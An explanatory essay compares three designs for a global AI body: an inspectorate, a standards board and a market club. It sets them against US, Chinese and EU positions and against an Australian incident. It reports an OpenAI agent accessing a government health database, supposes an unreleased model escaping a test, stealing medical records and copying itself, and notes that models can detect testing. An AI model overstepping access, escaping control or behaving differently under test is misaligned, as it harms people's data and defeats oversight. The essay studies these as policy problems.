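The US government has rejected a global authority several times. At the New Delhi summit in February, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". The official text of his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), begins with a reference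 to Vance's speech in Paris.

Kratsios repeated the objection at the Security Council on September 23. He said worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He wanted allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits instead. Trump also objects that slowing down would help China catch up.

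Yet three days before that meeting, the United States had proposed its system of incident warnings to China. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). So the Trump administration doesn't oppose all international arrangements on AI safety. It seems willing to exchange warnings with one rival but not to give an organisation authority over American companies. Kratsios's complaint about bureaucracy is a serious objection to a body that licenses models, but a much weaker one to an office that forwards incident reports.

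China's position sounds almost the opposite. At the same Security Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) noted that China is not against international oversight within a UN framework. China's 2023 initiative supported talks on a UN institution, which is close to what Norway and Finland asked UN members to explore.

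China still didn't sign the call. It had just founded its own organisation, and most of the governments behind the call are American allies or partners. It may also have disliked the request that outside evaluators get sufficient access to models, since this would apply to Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. Letting UN inspectors into data centres would commit China to much more than its general support for the UN does.

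Russia, which also has a veto in the Security Council, wants each state to decide its own controls. It also wants any international dialogue to work by consensus, which would let a single government block any decision.

### The EU's campaign

Von der Leyen began the EU's campaign in her State of the Union address in September. She said the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier", according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). At Davos in January, she had mentioned AI mainly as something to invest in.

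The EU renewed the campaign after the US midterm elections in November. Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, and EU officials hope a weakened Trump will be more open to a deal, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI governance but would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argued that incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to recur.

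Congress can give only limited help. It can give CAISI, the American testing centre, more money and staff, and it can pass a testing law if Trump signs it or two-thirds of each house votes to override his veto. But it can't negotiate with other governments, and a formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, including many Republicans.

The three forums aren't equally promising. The United States is due to chair the G7 in 2027 and could keep a new body off the agenda. At the UN, it can veto Security Council action but not a General Assembly resolution, which probably wouldn't be binding.

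The G20 looks better, because China is a member and Britain takes over the presidency from the United States. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the year-long presidency to broker a global AI agreement. The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also calls the presidency an opportunity, but says Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block a deal.

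### Three designs and one incident

People who call for a new body often have different ones in mind. The main candidates are an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a standards board like the Financial Stability Board, and a club of countries that sell market access in return for compliance. They would need quite different things from the two leading powers:

| Design | From Washington | From Beijing |
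| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectorate | a treaty or law that lets foreign inspectors into private laboratories and data centres | the same access, and protection for engineers who talk to inspectors |
| Standards board | CAISI as a working member, and permission for companies to share test results abroad | an institute that can speak for the government, and common testing methods |
| Market club | no signature, but also no tariffs or cut-offs in retaliation | no signature, but developers who accept tests before they sell or publish a model |

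Such a body would face cases like one in Australia, where the prime minister disclosed on September 23 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Suppose a worse incident happens next year, in which an unreleased American model gets out of a test, takes medical records from an Australian government computer and leaves a copy of itself on a server there.

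### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and they declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors then check the declarations by counting the material, sealing containers, installing cameras and taking samples. If they find a problem, they report it to a board of 35 governments, which can demand an explanation and refer the country to the Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone itself.

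An AI inspectorate could keep similar accounts of chips and large training runs. After the Australian incident, it would ask the US government for the developer's logs and send a team to the laboratory to check whether the model was contained and whether the developer had declared the test. The inspectorate could then tell every member what to look for on its own servers. If the United States refused to cooperate, the board could refer it to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

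The International Atomic Energy Agency is a poor model for overseeing the countries that matter most in frontier AI. It inspects mainly states without nuclear weapons. In the United States and China, its inspectors can visit only sites that the government has listed. An AI inspectorate with the same arrangement would monitor countries such as Norway closely but have little access to OpenAI or DeepSeek.

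The treaty banning chemical weapons is more encouraging. The United States and China both let international inspectors into private chemical plants under the treaty, even though those companies also have trade secrets. But US law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country. American negotiators would probably ask for similar exceptions for model weights. Even then, inspectors could learn something useful if they could run tests inside the AI laboratory.

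Slow enforcement is another problem. Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in August 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first UN sanctions came that December, more than four years after the plant became public. If AI agents kept improving for that long at the rate the UN panel estimates, the size of the tasks they can handle would double at least seven times.

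The IAEA has done better with accidents. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the 1986 Chernobyl explosion until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report any accident whose radiation might harm another country. A similar duty for AI wouldn't need inspectors, and Australia would learn about the escaped model from the US government rather than from its own logs.

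### A standards board like the financial one

The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal obligations, and the board works mostly through peer pressure. Its members agree on standards, review how well each country applies them and publish the results. Every year it also names the roughly 30 banks whose collapse would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. The list includes American and Chinese banks.

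A Technology Stability Board that worked this way would have no power over the developer in the Australian case. It could call the members' testing institutes together within a day or two, circulate a technical description of the escape and ask each government to check whether its own developers had the same weakness. It would revise the recommended tests over the following months and later publish which countries had adopted them. Australia and the United States would have to settle compensation between themselves.

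Governments don't even have an agreed definition of an AI incident. Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for one. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common ways to measure capabilities and classify incidents, and Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A board could start most of this work without access to secret models.

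The political obstacles are also smaller. Kratsios would probably call the board global governance, but the US Treasury already sits on the Financial Stability Board, and the Treasury Secretary leads the AI talks with China. An American official could join a similar body without letting any foreigner into a laboratory.

The main danger is that the board could work as intended and still not protect anyone. On March 15, 2023, Swiss regulators said that Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the list, met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later they had to arrange its emergency sale to UBS. A frontier model could likewise pass every agreed test and still be dangerous, especially since some models can tell when they are being tested. Members could also weaken the standards until everyone agreed, or adopt them without applying them.

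The companies may try to set the standards themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA works because federal law makes most brokers join and a federal agency supervises it. Without a similar law, a company could leave the AI body as soon as it disliked a ruling.

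### A club with a market

In a market club, members agree on common tests and allow only models that pass them to be sold in their countries. The best precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members stopped importing those chemicals from countries outside the treaty, which gave outsiders a reason to join, and every country in the UN eventually joined.

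A club could change the incentives to race. In the two-country game described earlier, racing was worth one point more than restraint, whatever the other country did. If the club closed its markets to the models of any country that raced, and that country lost more than one point as a result, restraint would become the better choice in every case. Each country would have to believe that the club would act, but would not have to trust the other country.

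Whether the threat works depends on the size of the club's market. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, $10 billion of it from club countries. If the tests cost $1 billion, the developer will take them. But if the White House then threatens to cancel $12 billion in government contracts because the company is showing its models to foreign testers, the company will lose less by leaving the club's market.

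The Montreal Protocol didn't face this difficulty, because the United States, then one of the largest producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, supported it. Trump has already threatened the EU over a fine for Google, and in June 2026 his government showed that it could cut foreigners off from a model at short notice.

The Australian case shows another weakness. The escaped model isn't on sale, so the club can't withdraw it from the market. It would have to suspend the developer's older models, which hospitals and banks in member countries may depend on, until the developer let evaluators check its laboratory. Businesses in those countries would press their governments to give in before the developer did. If a Chinese company had published the model's weights, the club could stop cloud companies from offering the model, but people would still download it.

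The EU already has many of these powers within its own borders, since the AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model. A club would mainly extend them to other countries' markets. Several large or wealthy countries signed the September call, including Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but none has agreed to block a model that another member rejects.

### What could come first

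The standards board looks like the most realistic first step, and it would make a market club easier to build. Once the board had agreed on a test, the EU, Canada or Singapore could each require it by law, and companies would have to pass one set of tests instead of several. A country could do this on its own, without waiting for the United States. An inspectorate will probably have to wait until the United States and China want to limit each other.

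Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. The responses to the financial crisis in 2009 and to Chernobyl in 1986 both fit this argument. The Hugging Face incident fits it less well, since it led to speeches, a Security Council meeting and two declarations, but not to an institution. This may be because the damage was limited.

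In 1986, governments agreed on the notification rules in five months, partly because the IAEA had published guidelines the year before on which accidents to report and what information to send.
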